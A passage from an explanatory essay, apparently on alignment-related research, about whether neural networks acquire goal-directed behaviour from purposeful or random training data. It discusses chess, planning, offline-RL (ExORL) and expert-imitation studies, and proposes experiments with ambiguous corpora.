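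The comparison can also depend on how the networks choose their moves. When both networks always played their top-ranked move, the illegal-move oracle beat the one trained on random games 58 percentage points more often than it beat the one trained on human games. When they sampled from their four most probable moves, the gap fell to 30 points.

In the planning study, the effect of the training data depended on the output format, but this interaction disappeared with more data. Emami and colleagues trained some models to write out the full state after every action. Without this extra text, models trained on random walks and on optimal plans both reached nearly every goal in Logistics. With it, the random-walk model reached 5% of goals and the optimal-plan model 98%. Adding back random walks that the researchers had discarded to equalise the corpora raised the average for models trained in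 this format to 97%. The 5% result alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence that random data can't teach planning in this format.

### A corpus that fits two explanations

A better test of bias would train the network on a corpus that a goal-using predictor and a goal-free predictor fit equally well, then test it on inputs where their predictions differ.

Linguists already use this design. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. "The dog that can swim will bark" separates the two rules, because the first produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) trained networks mostly on examples that fit both kinds of rule and tested them on examples that fit only one.

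A chess version could use training positions in which White can give checkmate in one move. The mating move is always a rook move to the eighth rank, and no other rook move reaches that rank. One predictor looks for the move that gives mate, and the other looks for a rook move to the eighth rank. Both choose the same move in every training position, so their losses are equal. In the test positions, only a queen move gives mate, but a rook can still move pointlessly to the eighth rank.

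A network might choose the rook move only because the rook rule is much simpler, so this result would not show that it could never learn to look for mate. Researchers could replace the rook rule with longer goal-free rules, such as a list of hundreds of positions and the piece to move in each, and find the length at which the network switches to looking for mate. This would also test Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that training favours search when search has a shorter description than the alternatives.

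Researchers could also add a few examples that separate the two rules to the training data. The vision study varied the share of such examples to test its networks' sensitivity to direct evidence. Suppose a learner initially favours the rook rule by 9 to 1, and each separating example is nine times as probable under the mating rule. If the learner followed Bayes' rule, one example would leave it undecided and two would make it favour the mating rule by 9 to 1. Real networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but researchers could still compare the strength of their biases by counting how many examples they need before they switch rules.

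The design can't rule out every other explanation. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020), which tested Google's language model BERT, points out that some unsuspected surface pattern might give the same answers as the grammatical rule. More varied tests can rule out particular patterns, but never all of them. Similarly, a chess network that found the queen move might have learned what a trapped king looks like without representing a win. To tell which, researchers would still need to find the supposed target inside the network and change it.

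### The same records, different learners

Another approach is to keep the data fixed and change the learner. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) does this with simulated bodies. In its method, ExORL, a program first moves a body, such as a two-legged walker or a robot arm, for a million steps without being given a task. The researchers then choose a task and calculate the reward each recorded step would have earned. Finally, a learner trains on the labelled records without trying any actions itself.

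The comparison covered five learners. The simplest, *behaviour cloning*, copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Copying is little use when the recorded actions have no consistent direction. If the recorded pushes are uniformly random between −1 and 1, a copier that minimises squared error does best by always choosing 0, so the body does nothing.

Another learner, TD3, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and learns to choose actions with high estimates. In simplified form, it trains the estimate towards

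$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action it would choose there, and $\gamma=0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose one record goes from A to B and another from B to C, where arrival earns a reward of 1. The step from B to C is worth 1, so the step from A to B is worth 0.99. TD3 can learn to travel from A to C even though no record contains the whole trip.

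On the undirected records, TD3 usually did best of the five learners, and behaviour cloning failed. TD3 nearly mastered standing and walking from one set of walker records, labelled with a different reward for each task, but did less well at running. On records from a system trained for one task, behaviour cloning did fairly well at that task, and the best learner was a version of TD3 that is also trained to stay close to the recorded actions.

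The best learner therefore depends on the data. Tuning may explain part of this dependence, because Yarats and colleagues used task-directed data from a simulated cheetah to choose the settings for three of the learners, including the modified TD3.

Another comparison used the same algorithm, TD3, with different walker records. Across four tasks, training on undirected records gave scores 106% higher on average than training on records from a system trained only to stand. For tasks that the data collector had not been trained on, a mixture with 25% undirected records worked nearly as well as undirected records alone.

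ExORL shows that a system can learn to pursue a target from actions that nobody chose for that purpose. But the experimenters supplied the target through the rewards, and behaviour cloning had no access to it. Copying undirected behaviour did work well when Zaheer and colleagues trained a network on random walks to navigate Wikipedia's links, because the network also received each walk's endpoint as its target.

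The ExORL records are also less aimless than the random chess games, because only one of the nine collecting programs chose its actions uniformly at random. The others sought out surprising states, tried to cover more of the environment or practised distinct skills. The random program's records were much less useful for the walker than those from three representative exploring programs. But its records were the best for the robot arm, because the exploring programs kept moving the arm outside the area where it could earn a reward.

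*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the distinction between copying and reward-based learning. It explains that behaviour cloning can't easily outperform whoever produced the records, and recommends cloning as the first baseline for offline reinforcement learning. If a more sophisticated method can't beat that baseline, the records may not contain enough information for reliable improvement.

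Reward-based learning has a different weakness. It estimates the value of actions that never appear in the records and selects actions with high estimates, so it tends to choose those it has overestimated. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this problem in systems that learn from ExORL records before they receive a task. In a simulated maze, the overestimates were larger when there were fewer records and when a random program, rather than a novelty-seeking one, had collected them. The proposed remedy deliberately biases the learner towards caution by lowering the estimated value of unrecorded actions, so even successful learning from random actions depends on assumptions built into the learner.

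### What the actors knew

Records of purposeful action can also omit the information that the actor relied on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert already knew where the prize was.

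A network trained on these records would make the same mistake as the padlock network of Douglas and colleagues, predicting success even for its own choice, which has only an even chance of being right. In symbols,

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12.$$

Here $a$ is the choice of a box, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone made the choice without knowing where the prize was. The choice counts as evidence about the prize's location in the first probability but not in the second. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating an uninformed choice as evidence a self-delusion.

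If the recorded player had opened boxes at random, both probabilities would be one half, and the network's predictions about its own choices would be correct. Expert and random records can therefore differ in whether actions reveal the player's hidden knowledge, as well as in coverage and predictability. Switching from one kind of record to the other could change how well a network acts even if it has no goal in either case.

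The mistake can persist even when the network gets feedback. In a second example, an expert repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model of this expert chooses machine 3 and wins nothing. The expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best machine, and a loss is a third as likely. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best. It should count only the loss, which cuts the odds to a third. In one published run, a model that made this mistake chose a wrong machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. Models that didn't treat their own choices as evidence kept exploring and mostly settled on the best machine.

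More expert records would not solve the problem, even if they included every possible sequence of choices and results, because they would still leave out what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues instead propose training in which the network makes its own choice and the expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done. The network is penalised if it gave the expert's choice a low probability, but training then continues from the network's own choice.

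This needs an expert who can respond, because old records don't show what would have followed if the network had chosen differently. A record that does contain the network's choice may come from a game in which the prize was elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from such records as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden facts.

So a network trained on expert behavior may act badly even if the purposeful data gave it goal-directed structure, because it may attribute an expert's knowledge to itself and misjudge the situation. This error should be smaller in chess and Othello, where the moves determine the board and the only hidden facts are about the players, such as their skill. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible whenever observations reveal enough about the hidden facts.

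*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) develops this into an alternative to the view that purpose requires reward. It describes an ideal learner that considers every program in a broad computable class, favours shorter ones, and updates its beliefs from the world's responses but not from its own actions. Ortega proves that if the learner sometimes finds out from the world what it should have done, it departs substantially from that behaviour only finitely many times.

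Reward is then just one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations and language. The result concerns an ideal learner that no real network matches. It still depends on the learner as well as the data, because the learner's preference for short programs and special treatment of its own actions are built in.

### From small networks to language models

These results may not apply to large language models at all, because most of the comparisons used small networks trained from scratch on one narrow world. Emami and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings from such networks extend to the planning problems they studied, which need a pretrained model.

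Pretraining can also change a model's biases. The study of BERT found evidence that a network with little built-in preference for grammatical structure can acquire one from raw text. *How poor is the stimulus?* accepts that large internet corpora can have this effect, but did not find it in networks trained on speech addressed to children. A small network that shows no bias towards goals is therefore poor evidence that a language model has none, since the language model may have acquired one from its pretraining data.

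The usual reply is that simple worlds let researchers develop methods they couldn't otherwise check. Li and colleagues hoped their Othello techniques would eventually be useful for natural language. That is a good reason to do the experiments, but it doesn't show that the findings themselves carry over.

One counterexample refutes a universal claim, whatever the size of the network. The Manhattan network trained on random walks learned to steer towards a destination, so networks don't need records of purposeful travel to learn this. But estimates of how much the data matter can change with the network's size and earlier training.

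Researchers can't make the missing comparison directly with large models, because people wrote most of the text used to train them and there is no equally rich body of English without authors. But researchers could train several models with different pretraining on the same ambiguous corpus. If the models consistently made different choices across repeated runs where the explanations diverge, the difference would have to come from their architecture or their earlier data. To tell which, researchers would need models that differed in only one of the two.
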